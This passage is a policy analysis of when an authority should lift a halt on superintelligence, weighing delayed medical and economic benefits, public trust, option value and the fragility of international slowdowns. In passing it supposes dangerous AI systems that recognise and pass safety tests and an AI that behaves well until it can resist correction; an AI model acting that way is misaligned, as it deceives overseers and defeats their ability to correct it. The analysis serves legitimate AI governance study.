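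Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant project or an international body with broad discretion over timing, and such a body might run a worldwide halt. An authority could partly correct for the bias by giving patients and older people a formal say in its reviews. It shouldn't assume that people who have had long lives care little about living longer. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

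### What delay costs in income and services

Safe AI might also make people much richer, and an overdue declaration would delay that too. The economist Charles Jones studied how long people should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Houlden (2024) explains in *The AI Dilemma* that Jones assumes people choose the running time in advance and growth stops when they switch the AI off. In Jones's model the danger comes from each year of use, whereas in Bostrom's models it comes all at launch.

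According to Bostrom, how long to run a risky AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already rich. In a simplified calculation, the AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people's wellbeing starts at 6 on some scale. The best running time maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the wellbeing of the survivors. If every 10% rise in income adds about 0.1 to wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead levels off and can never exceed 7, they should run it for only four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

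The second assumption seems closer to how most people feel about risking their lives for money, at least in rich countries. But Jones's tolerable risk rises sharply if AI also lowers the death rate, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra income does. If so, an authority that has to defend a longer halt should worry more about delayed cures than about slower growth. Slower growth may also hurt people in poor countries more, because higher incomes could buy them food and medicine that people elsewhere already have.

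*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the downside of a much shorter delay. Its model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which this period takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. In the model, regulators want to cap the monthly risk, but also want no stage of development to arrive more than a year late, because a rival might then take the lead.

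In the plan that Gan examines most closely, an AI developer devotes all its computing power to safety research for 12 months, then follows the original 18-month path. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to more safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers receive no AI services during these 30 months, so they lose everything they would have received in the first two years. Over five years they lose only 13% of the value, since AI services would be far better and more plentiful towards the end.

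The 8% risk depends on how much each month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan bases an estimate on the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause. The plan leaves an 8% risk if safety research is 69% as productive as that estimate. If the estimate is exactly right, the plan leaves a 2% risk, and a different plan with seven and a half months of initial safety research would leave an 8% risk but reduce customers' loss to 4.1% of five-year services. If research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no plan can meet both the risk cap and the one-year limit on delay.

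Gan also assumes that developers obey the rules, that their computing power keeps growing at the same pace, and that the danger ends when AI reaches the top-expert level. The most important assumption is that lessons from early models make later ones safer. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, the plan would work only if safety research were more productive than estimated. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk. In one such example from Gan, limiting the computing power for research on more capable AI raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because developers spend longer with each dangerous model.

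The 13% loss overstates the harm of the delay because Gan doesn't adjust for the chance that a catastrophe ends AI services altogether. At full speed, there is only a 25% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. With the delay, there is a 92% chance of keeping 87% of the services, which is worth about 80% of the full amount in expectation. On these numbers, customers who cared only about AI services would want the delay. If the danger had already passed, they would not have this reason to want a second year of delay.

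### Would a halt withhold the benefits at all?

A halt on superintelligence doesn't have to stop people from using weaker AI. *The perpetual technological cage* quotes the superintelligence statement, which calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. The statement's signatories still expect that other AI tools may greatly improve health and prosperity. If doctors and researchers can use those tools throughout the halt, L includes only the additional benefits of the forbidden AI.

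Suppose superintelligence would eventually prevent 80% of the 60 million deaths each year, and the tools permitted during the delay could prevent 50%. A year's delay would then lead to 18 million additional deaths, compared with 48 million without those tools. If we count only people alive today, AI risk would have to fall by about 0.2 percentage points a year to justify waiting, rather than 0.6.

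It is uncertain how much the permitted tools could do. Carlsmith thinks narrow systems, or ones that don't pursue long-term goals of their own, might provide many of the same benefits as more dangerous AI. But he suspects that people who favour this approach underestimate the benefits they would give up. The safest tools may be the least useful for open-ended research, and a halt strict enough to stop secret projects might also deprive hospitals and laboratories of computing power.

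The number of deaths a halt would cause also depends on what limits medical progress. If a superintelligence's cure would take ten years to reach patients whenever it was found, finding it a year later would still mean that patients received it a year later, so long clinical trials alone don't show that a halt would cause few deaths. Limited testing capacity is a stronger reason to think so. If weaker AI already supplied more promising drugs than laboratories and hospitals could test, a superintelligence would save few additional lives until somebody expanded that capacity or found a way round the trials.

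Better medicine during a halt would also make waiting safer. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would expose them to a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. One reader complained that he had treated medical progress as a side issue when it might be the best alternative to a rushed launch. Bostrom agreed that treatments against ageing would justify a longer wait, but said progress on them has been slow. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late, when better AI is available.

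An authority could therefore reduce the harm from declaring late even before it knows when the danger will end. It could pay for clinical trials and give medical researchers priority access to permitted AI, which would help whether or not superintelligence ever turned out to be safe. This would also weaken the argument for ending the halt early, so companies that wanted to build superintelligence might not welcome it.

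When controls apply to AI that already exists, patients lose only what the controllers withhold. If the controllers share treatments only with their own citizens, or allow almost no medical research for fear of misuse, people elsewhere could lose nearly as much as under a halt. None of these models includes controllers who use the AI to dominate everyone else. A LessWrong reader told Bostrom that this was a serious gap because permanent servitude could be worse than death. In that case, longer life expectancy would not mean that a policy had succeeded.

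## What each error does to public trust

An authority that times its declaration badly can also lose public trust, which it would need to deal with any later danger. Trust here covers belief in warnings about AI, willingness to comply with restrictions, and confidence in the institution that makes the declaration. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, someone who thinks a government is too relaxed about an epidemic may have no confidence in it and still take more precautions than it asks for.

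A halt on AI would require little of most citizens. Compliance would matter mainly among AI developers, chip makers and other governments, but voters' confidence would help determine whether the halt survived the next election.

If danger returns after a premature declaration, people will doubt the authority's judgement just when it has to ask them for a second halt. The earlier worked example assumed a 50% chance that nobody would stop a dangerous system in time, which made the overall risk 1%. If distrust raised that chance to 75%, the overall risk would be 1.5%.

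India's experience with Covid-19 shows how quickly an optimistic verdict can turn out to be wrong. On 7 March 2021 the health minister, Harsh Vardhan, said that the country was in the "endgame" of the pandemic. India was then recording fewer than 20,000 new cases a day. By early May it was recording more than 400,000 a day, and hospitals were running out of oxygen. The minister's remark did not lift any restrictions, and a more contagious variant drove much of the surge, so it's impossible to say how much official optimism contributed. But large election rallies and a huge religious festival went ahead that spring, and critics held the remark against the government.

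Declaring the period over too late damages public trust more slowly than declaring it over too early. As years pass without a catastrophe, people may conclude that officials invented the danger or are prolonging the emergency to keep their powers.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

The same suspicion can fall on an authority that did everything right. In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that these machines would read 2000 as 1900, causing banks, airlines and power grids to fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax.

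People who thought the Y2K repairs were unnecessary had some evidence, since Italy and several other countries had prepared much less and also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on old software and benefited from work done elsewhere. Engineers could at least demonstrate the Y2K fault by setting a computer's clock forward. Nobody can safely run a misaligned superintelligence to show what a halt prevented, and a worldwide halt would leave no country outside it for comparison.

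Even the best possible policy would usually look mistaken afterwards. If a premature declaration is 1,000 times as bad as a needless wait, an authority should keep waiting when the probability of danger is 0.5%. In 199 out of 200 such situations, the danger would already be over. Critics who called the wait unnecessary would nearly always be right that the danger had passed, even though waiting was the right decision.

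### Tornado warnings

Much of the research on false alarms concerns tornadoes, because about three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than expected and injured 14% to 32% more. A natural explanation is that people who had heard many false alarms were less likely to take shelter.

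The casualty records don't show who took shelter, however. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of severe weather about what they had done. With each additional ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm rate, the odds that residents had taken protective action were about 18% lower. But the actual rate did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. About 65% rated the frequency at only 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Something other than false alarms may therefore explain why people in counties with higher rates were less likely to act, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution in interpreting the result.

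A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States. The average respondent's county had a false-alarm rate of about 87%, but respondents put it at 39%. The actual rate did not predict whether they said they had acted on a warning. While 44% agreed that a false alarm would make them more critical of future warnings, 58% agreed that it would make them more likely to listen and follow directions. People reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger.

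The survey relies on people's own accounts, and they may remember themselves as more prudent than they were. Deaths are a more objective measure, so the survey doesn't overturn Simmons and Sutter's result. It does suggest that many people forgive a false alarm when obeying it means spending an hour in the basement. They might be less forgiving of a halt that delayed medical progress by years.

Missing a real danger also damages trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought their tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a future warning. For volcanoes, missed eruptions seem to do more harm than false alarms. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* reports that experts later judged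 the 1976 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although no eruption followed. It contrasts this with the lasting criticism over failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019. These cases are too few to settle the matter, but the La Soufrière evacuation resembles an AI halt more than a tornado warning does, because it was a single long and expensive precaution.

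### How long emergencies wear people out

People can stop responding to warnings even when the danger is real. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices around more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly at first, but the response faded as the war went on. Neither finding shelter closer by nor learning to ignore unreliable alerts explained the decline. The response was weakest where people had recently spent the most time under alert. The researchers estimate that people could have avoided another 8% to 15% of civilian casualties in the later months if they had kept responding as they did at the start.

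If an authority keeps a halt in force too long, people may stop paying attention before the next real danger arrives, even if none of the authority's warnings was wrong. This loss of attention belongs in L, the harm from a needless further year of emergency measures, along with the lost cures and income.

Covid-19 restrictions had a similar effect. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which making a lockdown longer reduced people's acceptance of it more than making it stricter or less flexible did. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* summarises a survey of seven European countries and the United States in which fatigue grew with time, with the strictness of the rules, and when the pandemic became less severe. If an AI halt followed the same pattern, public patience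 would run out fastest when the danger was fading but not yet gone.

Fatigue can turn people against the political system as well as the rules. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* found that people in four Western democracies tended to express less support for the political system at times when they felt more burdened by the pandemic, though support for democracy itself held up. The damage may be temporary, since fatigue in Denmark and Germany rose until March 2021 but had fallen by September, according to *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*.

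Restrictions don't always reduce trust. Boehm, Boadu and colleagues (2023), in *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19*, surveyed the same 873 people in England eight times between October 2020 and December 2021. Only 28% trusted the government to control the virus around New Year 2021, when cases peaked and ministers had lagged behind scientific advice. Trust then rose during a strict national lockdown, which most of the public supported, and reached 44% in late March, when vaccination was well under way, cases were low and the government was beginning to ease the rules.

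People's opinions of the measures mattered a great deal in both directions:

| Opinion of the government's measures | Share who trusted it to control the virus |
|---|---|
| About right | 76% |
| Went too far | 22% |
| Did not go far enough | 18% |

An authority can therefore lose trust by seeming too strict or too lax, and when the public is divided, it will seem one or the other to some people. The table doesn't show whether the distrust or the disapproval came first, since people who already distrusted the government may have disliked whatever it did. Party loyalty mattered too. About 63% of Conservative supporters trusted the Conservative government on this question, compared with 18% of Labour supporters.

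Trust had fallen again by July 2021. Boehm and colleagues suggest that people may have disliked the government's decision to lift the remaining legal limits on 19 July while cases were rising. The timing only partly supports this. The July survey ended the day before the limits were lifted, so it could have captured anger about the plan but not about its results. Trust was also slightly higher in the next survey, in early September.

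How much trust affects behaviour is also uncertain. *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour* found that, across 23 countries, people who trusted their government more were somewhat more likely to report washing their hands, avoiding crowds and isolating themselves. But Boehm and colleagues doubt that more trust would necessarily have made people in England more compliant, because party loyalty complicates the relationship.

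### Crying wolf about AI

Bostrom lists two ways in which efforts to pause AI could make people less willing to act later. First, governments might pause too early, before AI was dangerous enough for the pause to achieve much. People would then conclude that it had been pointless and might refuse to support another when it was needed. Second, governments might ignore calls for a pause without a catastrophe following. Those who had called for the pause would lose credibility, and people would take later calls for safety work less seriously.

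He gives no evidence of how likely these possibilities are. The tornado research gives some reason to worry, but it concerns frequent warnings that prove right or wrong within hours. A warning about superintelligence might cover decades, so its supporters could always say that the catastrophe was still to come. That might protect their credibility for a while, but it might also make their warning look unfalsifiable.

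Companies that warn about AI while selling it are especially likely to lose public trust. David Sacks already describes Amodei's plan for a slowdown as regulatory capture. If a halt kept new competitors out for ten years and no danger became visible, many more people would probably agree with him, whether or not the halt had prevented a disaster. They might dismiss a later warning from the same companies, even one based on evidence only the companies had.

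Bostrom also thinks that calls for a pause might do some good even if they fail, for example by attracting money for safety research or encouraging governments to prepare. These benefits could partly make up for any credibility lost by warning early.

### Does publishing the probability help?

An authority might lose less trust if it gave the probability that the danger persists instead of only announcing whether the danger is over. Experiments on weather forecasts support this idea. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each day whether to salt a town's roads. The participants were 354 students, salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000 (PR Newswire, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 2015).

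With those costs, salting is worth the money whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%, so even ideal advice produces many false alarms. In the standard version, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms. When the researchers added nine more, raising the share to 68%, participants trusted the advice less, followed it less often and earned less. The effect was moderate. Telling participants the probability of a freeze improved their compliance and decisions more than reducing the number of false alarms did.

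Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, tested ways of communicating uncertainty when forecasts keep changing. They showed 489 students 40 simulated storms, each with seven updates, and asked them when to take shelter from a possible tornado. Students trusted and understood the forecasts most, and made the best decisions, when the forecasts gave a percentage. They trusted colour codes least, and the codes led them to overestimate the likelihood of a tornado and to confuse likelihood with severity. A red, amber and green scale for AI danger could easily cause the same confusion.

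Expressing forecasts as probabilities doesn't fully protect a forecaster from losing trust after a false alarm. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, gave farmers probabilistic forecasts in experimental games. Farmers who experienced false alarms believed the forecasts less, did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service. Brief attempts to improve their understanding of probability had little effect. Farmers who rely on the weather for their income may be a better guide to public reactions than psychology students earning course credit, although they too were playing a game.

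The bigger difficulty for AI is that nobody could check the numbers. People can check weather forecasts over time by seeing whether it freezes on about 30% of the nights given a 30% chance of frost. An authority that put the danger from AI at 0.5% would have no such record, and experts who thought the real figure was ten times higher or lower could not prove it wrong. The authority could at least show this disagreement by giving a range. Gulacsik and colleagues cite earlier research in which people understood ranges and sometimes found them more credible than single figures.

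Publishing the reasons for a decision could help public trust where the number can't. Boehm and colleagues recommend that governments explain more openly how they use scientific advice. An AI authority could publish the evidence behind its decision, the downsides it weighed and the findings that would change its mind. It could also state that some danger would remain, as WHO did when it declared the end of Ebola transmission in West Africa.

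## Whether irreversible losses justify waiting

Lost trust can recover, and a late cure still helps the patients who live to receive it, but nobody can undo human extinction. This difference leads many people to think that an authority should keep waiting almost regardless of the cost. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A premature declaration can cause a permanent loss.
2. Waiting costs only time.
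3. People learn more about the danger while they wait.
4. The authority should therefore wait until it is nearly certain that the danger is over.

The argument for waiting is attractive because it doesn't require a precise estimate of the danger. Anyone who fears an existential catastrophe will accept that a premature declaration could cause a permanent loss. The claims that waiting only causes delay and that people will learn more in the meantime are much more doubtful. A long period of central control might end in lock-in, which would be a far greater loss than the delay, and people might learn very little.

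### Option value

Economists worked out in the 1970s when it is worth postponing an irreversible choice. The founding papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). Both show that decision-makers who expect to learn more have an extra reason, called option value, to delay a step that nobody can reverse.

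The usual example is a forest that its owner could clear for farming. In OECD's *Quasi-option value*, an owner who keeps the forest for now will later find out whether it contains something precious, such as useful genetic material. Keeping it forever is worth 320 in total if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If the forest contains nothing precious, an owner who waited to decide can therefore clear it and get 140, while an owner who promised to keep it forever gets only 60.

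Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the result in a general form. Let D be the later value of developing the land and P the later value of preserving it, both uncertain today. Option value is then

average of max(D, P) − max(average of D, average of P).

An owner who will learn the truth before choosing never does worse than one who must choose without learning it, because the first can take whichever option turns out better, while the second can only take the option that is better on average. This holds even if the owner isn't especially afraid of risk.

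Fisher stressed that the option to postpone is valuable only because its owner can learn by waiting and still act on what they learn. The OECD chapter adds that people gain nothing from delay if they can't resolve their ignorance. So a halt that produces no new evidence about AI has no option value, even if a mistaken declaration would be terrible.

Even when option value is real, it may be small compared with other considerations. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued the chance to learn for another year at more than 75% of what they would have paid for the improvement. These studies provide little evidence about AI, but they show that knowing a loss is irreversible and uncertain isn't enough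 to decide how long to wait.

### A worked example

Imagine that an authority can lift a halt on AI now or after one period. If AI is safe, people gain 1 in each of two periods in which they can use it. If it is dangerous, lifting the halt causes a permanent loss of 100. As before, q is the probability that the danger persists. Lifting now is then worth, on average,

2(1 − q) − 100q.

If the only alternative is never to lift the halt, which has a value of zero, the authority should lift it whenever this sum is positive, that is, when q is below 2/102, or 1.96%.

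Now give the authority a perfect test that takes one period. If it waits, it will lift the halt only if AI is safe, and people will have one period left to benefit, so waiting is worth 1 − q. Lifting now is better only if

2(1 − q) − 100q > 1 − q,

which is true when q is below 1/101, or 0.99%. The chance to learn has roughly halved the acceptable probability of danger.

| Probability of danger | Lift now | Wait for a perfect test | Never lift |
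|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.49 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 0.47 | 0.985 | 0 |
| 5% | −3.1 | 0.95 | 0 |

At a probability of 5%, an authority without the test would never lift the halt, so the option value is 0.95. At 0.5%, the authority should lift the halt immediately even though a perfect test is available, because waiting would avert an average loss of 0.5 but forgo an average benefit of 0.995.

Real safety tests are far from perfect. If the test detects only half of all dangerous systems, an authority that waits and then lifts the halt after a pass can expect

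(1 − q) − 50q.

Waiting for the test and then lifting has exactly half the value of lifting now. On average, it does less good when lifting now would do good, and it still does harm when lifting now would do harm. Waiting is therefore never the best choice, and the threshold returns to 1.96%.

A poor test doesn't make AI any safer to release. If q is 5%, the authority should never lift the halt, since lifting it even after a pass would be worth −1.55 on average. Waiting for the test result is then no longer useful, and the only choice is between lifting the halt now and a permanent ban.

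The test has to catch more than half of the dangerous cases here because waiting gives up half of the benefits. If people could benefit for ten periods, waiting for one would give up only a tenth of the benefits, and a test that caught more than a tenth of the dangerous cases could be worth waiting for. If dangerous AI systems recognised the test and passed it 90% of the time, as in an earlier example, it would catch exactly a tenth of them, which is still not quite enough.

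So far, waiting has cost only time. Suppose the test is perfect but there is a 5% chance that something goes permanently wrong during the wait, such as a war over the halt or a lasting seizure of power. This causes a loss of 50 and prevents any later benefit. Waiting is now worth

0.95(1 − q) − 2.5,

and a permanent ban is no longer a safe alternative, because the same thing could go wrong under it. The authority should lift the halt now if q is below about 3.5%. A fairly small risk from waiting has more than tripled the threshold, although the test is perfect and the loss from waiting is only half as bad as the loss from lifting too early.

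All four cases follow the earlier threshold formula, L / (L + E). With a perfect test, L is 1 and E is 100. The poor test lowers E to 50. The danger of waiting raises L to 3.55 and lowers E to 97.5.

The asymmetry argument still fails at larger stakes if both choices can end in disaster. If both permanent losses were 100 times as large, the loss from lifting too early would be 10,000 and the loss from a disaster during the wait would be 5,000. The threshold would fall to 0.01% if waiting were harmless. With the 5% chance of disaster during the wait, it falls only to 2.5%, which is 5% multiplied by one half, the ratio of the two losses. At such stakes, the lost time hardly matters, and the authority has to compare one permanent loss with another.

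### Learning by waiting

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the same assumption about dangerous technology. In their model, an economy can switch its industries one by one from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the industries that have adopted it by then won't be able to switch back. A disaster does more harm if the technology has become more powerful. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

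An industry should switch to a technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected yearly loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance that the industry can't switch back, times everything it would lose from then on. The best policy is usually to start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

In the paper's illustration, the new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half of the industries can't switch back, and the yearly damage is one to five times what an industry produces. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

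A better technology can warrant slower adoption because the damage it does also grows faster. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss, and one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times. Delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But on the same numbers, the first and safest industries should switch after about 9 years with the faster technology and about 18 with the slower one, so the extra caution applies to the most dangerous uses.

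The result reverses when a disaster would cost an industry less than the new technology produces. Faster improvement is then a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption could also be best if regulation prevented misuse.

Applying the 40 or 60 years to a halt would be a mistake. After 40 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls from 20% to about 3%, but only because a disaster would probably have happened by then. The paper assumes that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology, since they can recognise many misuses before it becomes widespread. That may be true of disinformation, one of the paper's examples, but it can't be true of a misaligned superintelligence that nobody has built. Years without a disaster under a complete halt would therefore not by themselves lower the 20% chance.

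### Learning by doing

If people discover a technology's harms mainly by using it, waiting can keep them ignorant. Gans (2024) models this over two periods in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In the model, people don't initially know whether AI is harmful, and the more widely they adopt it in the first period, the more likely they are to find out before the second.

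Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 10. If people can't learn whether AI is harmful, they should adopt it only when the probability of harm is below 10%. If they can learn by using it and can stop, the limit rises to about 18%, because they can use the risky first period to find out whether to continue.

If people can't stop using AI once they adopt it, the prospect of learning more about the risk can either lower or raise how much they should adopt at first. At an 8% probability of harm, people who can't learn would adopt AI fully, but those who can should start at about 64% of full adoption. At 11%, people who can't learn would refuse AI, but those who can should start at about 45%. A limited start gives them evidence without committing them to the full damage.

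Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting AI. The effect on adoption in the first period, compared with having no way to learn, is as follows:

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

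Optimists here are people who would adopt AI even if they couldn't learn any more about it. The right choice for an irreversible technology can be to delay or to start cautiously, depending on where the evidence comes from.

Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people would survive and could study. Learning by doing is a terrible way to find out whether a superintelligence will kill everyone, but it makes more sense for weaker systems, whose failures could teach researchers about misalignment while people can still correct them. The value of those lessons depends on whether they hold for much more capable systems. A strict halt would prevent some of this learning, and the authority that imposed it would have to rely on evidence from theory, laboratory work and the systems it still allowed.

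### A moving limit instead of one long wait

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back. The company wants to expand more than society would, either because it doesn't suffer all the harm or because it keeps an outsized share of the gains. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't. Expanding reveals more about the technology but may commit everyone to a dangerous one. Waiting also reveals something, but it delays the benefits.

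A side effect might appear only after the technology has run at a certain scale for a certain time, so a small trial would never reveal it and a rapid expansion would reveal it too late. An AI system that behaved well until it had enough influence to resist correction would be an example.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best protection in the worst case. The regulator caps how far the company may have scaled up by a given date and updates the cap as evidence arrives, each time choosing the level it would pick if it ran the technology itself. A company that knows nothing extra and expands right up to the cap therefore does exactly what the regulator would have done. If the company stays below the cap, it has seen a reason for caution, and because it is keener to expand than society is, its restraint also benefits society.

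They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one a regulator would never want to replace later, as long as the technology has a finite number of levels. The regulator therefore doesn't have to commit to it in advance. This matters for a halt because officials who promise to lift it under certain conditions may prefer to keep it when those conditions arrive. An adaptive limit also reduces the loss from any single mistake, as do the continuing restrictions that Carlsmith prefers.

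The proof assumes a single regulator that shares society's interests and can enforce its limit, so it doesn't cover rival governments, secret projects or officials who enjoy their power. The guarantee also depends on the regulator's evidence. If a dangerous system passes every test, the limit will rise when it shouldn't. However, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if researchers can make a dangerous technology safe over time. Waiting then allows time for repairs as well as learning, which is closer to what most supporters of an AI halt want from it.

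### Why a slowdown may not last

None of these economic models includes the possibility that the restrictions collapse. The OECD chapter describes a similar omission in arguments for postponing action on climate change until the science improves. The planet keeps warming while people wait, so waiting may also lead to irreversible damage.

The AI Futures Project made this problem central to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026. In the plan, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), co-author Larsen says development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". AI would improve under a rising capability limit until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of the best human experts. Those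 systems would work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.

The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why it doesn't simply recommend waiting as long as it takes. Besides three main reasons, he notes that the danger from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats builds up during a delay.

The most important reason is that agreements break down. Alexander notes that START and New START together lasted a few decades, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) reports that New START expired on 5 February 2026, after President Trump declined a Russian proposal to respect its central limits for another year. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) reports that over the past 20 years the United States and Russia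 have both ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties.

A halt on AI would need strict verification, which governments rarely agree to. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The paper also found that the most durable verification began when rivals could lose everything if cheating went undetected. The United States and China might be in that position if both came to fear superintelligence.

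*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the yearly risk is constant, it is about 6.7%, and the cumulative chance reaches 75% after 20 years and 87.5% after 30. The yearly risk might fall as governments got used to the agreement, or rise as the gains from breaking it grew. A later collapse would also release a larger overhang of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that developers might then have ten or even a hundred times as much as before.

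Hidden computing power also becomes more dangerous with time. By the plan's estimates, inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach the point at which its AI could rapidly improve itself. The decade estimate seems to depend on the agreement slowing research into better AI methods. At the ordinary pace of improvement that Carlsmith cites, better methods would take about four years to make up for having only 1.5% of the chips. If regulators could only halve that pace, as one LessWrong commenter expects, it would take about eight years.

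Cheaper hardware would also make it harder for countries to check that others are keeping to a deal. Today they can check without trusting each other, because the largest data centres are hard to hide. They could no longer do so if a few scattered machines in university laboratories were enough to train a dangerous system.

These problems change the purpose of a slowdown. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that five years of well-organised safety research could reduce the danger more than ten years of merely pausing. Its estimates of the chance of a great future are 95% after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after a ten-year slowdown that only caps computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and 95% looks optimistic beside Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. Kokotajlo still prefers the plan because he thinks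 every alternative is worse.

A 15% risk is far above any threshold in the worked example, and it would be unacceptable if perfect safety were available. But perfect safety isn't available if the alternative is a halt that will probably collapse into a race. Plan A also allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment, though it calls for using the time well because the pause is unlikely to last.

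### The case for a longer halt

Supporters of a longer halt can accept that agreements often fail and still want to wait. MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which could take decades. Many people who favour a long halt do so partly because they doubt that expert-level AI can help. They think any AI capable of solving the hard parts of alignment would already be too dangerous to use. If they are right, Plan A would spend its ten years moving towards AI that is too dangerous to use.

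Governments could also make a collapse less harmful. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project announced the plan, one commenter proposed dismantling the supply chain for advanced chips. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories and the specialised machines that print chips, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. If the agreement then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge AI again. They could use that time to negotiate a new agreement.

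The commenter expects that a long halt would improve the world's chances even without a breakthrough in alignment. Europe is far more peaceful and democratic than it was in 1926. If the great powers of 2126 trusted one another as France and Germany do now, they could restart AI development much more carefully. That might happen, but a European who predicted in 1926 that the continent would become more peaceful and democratic would have been badly wrong for the next 20 years.

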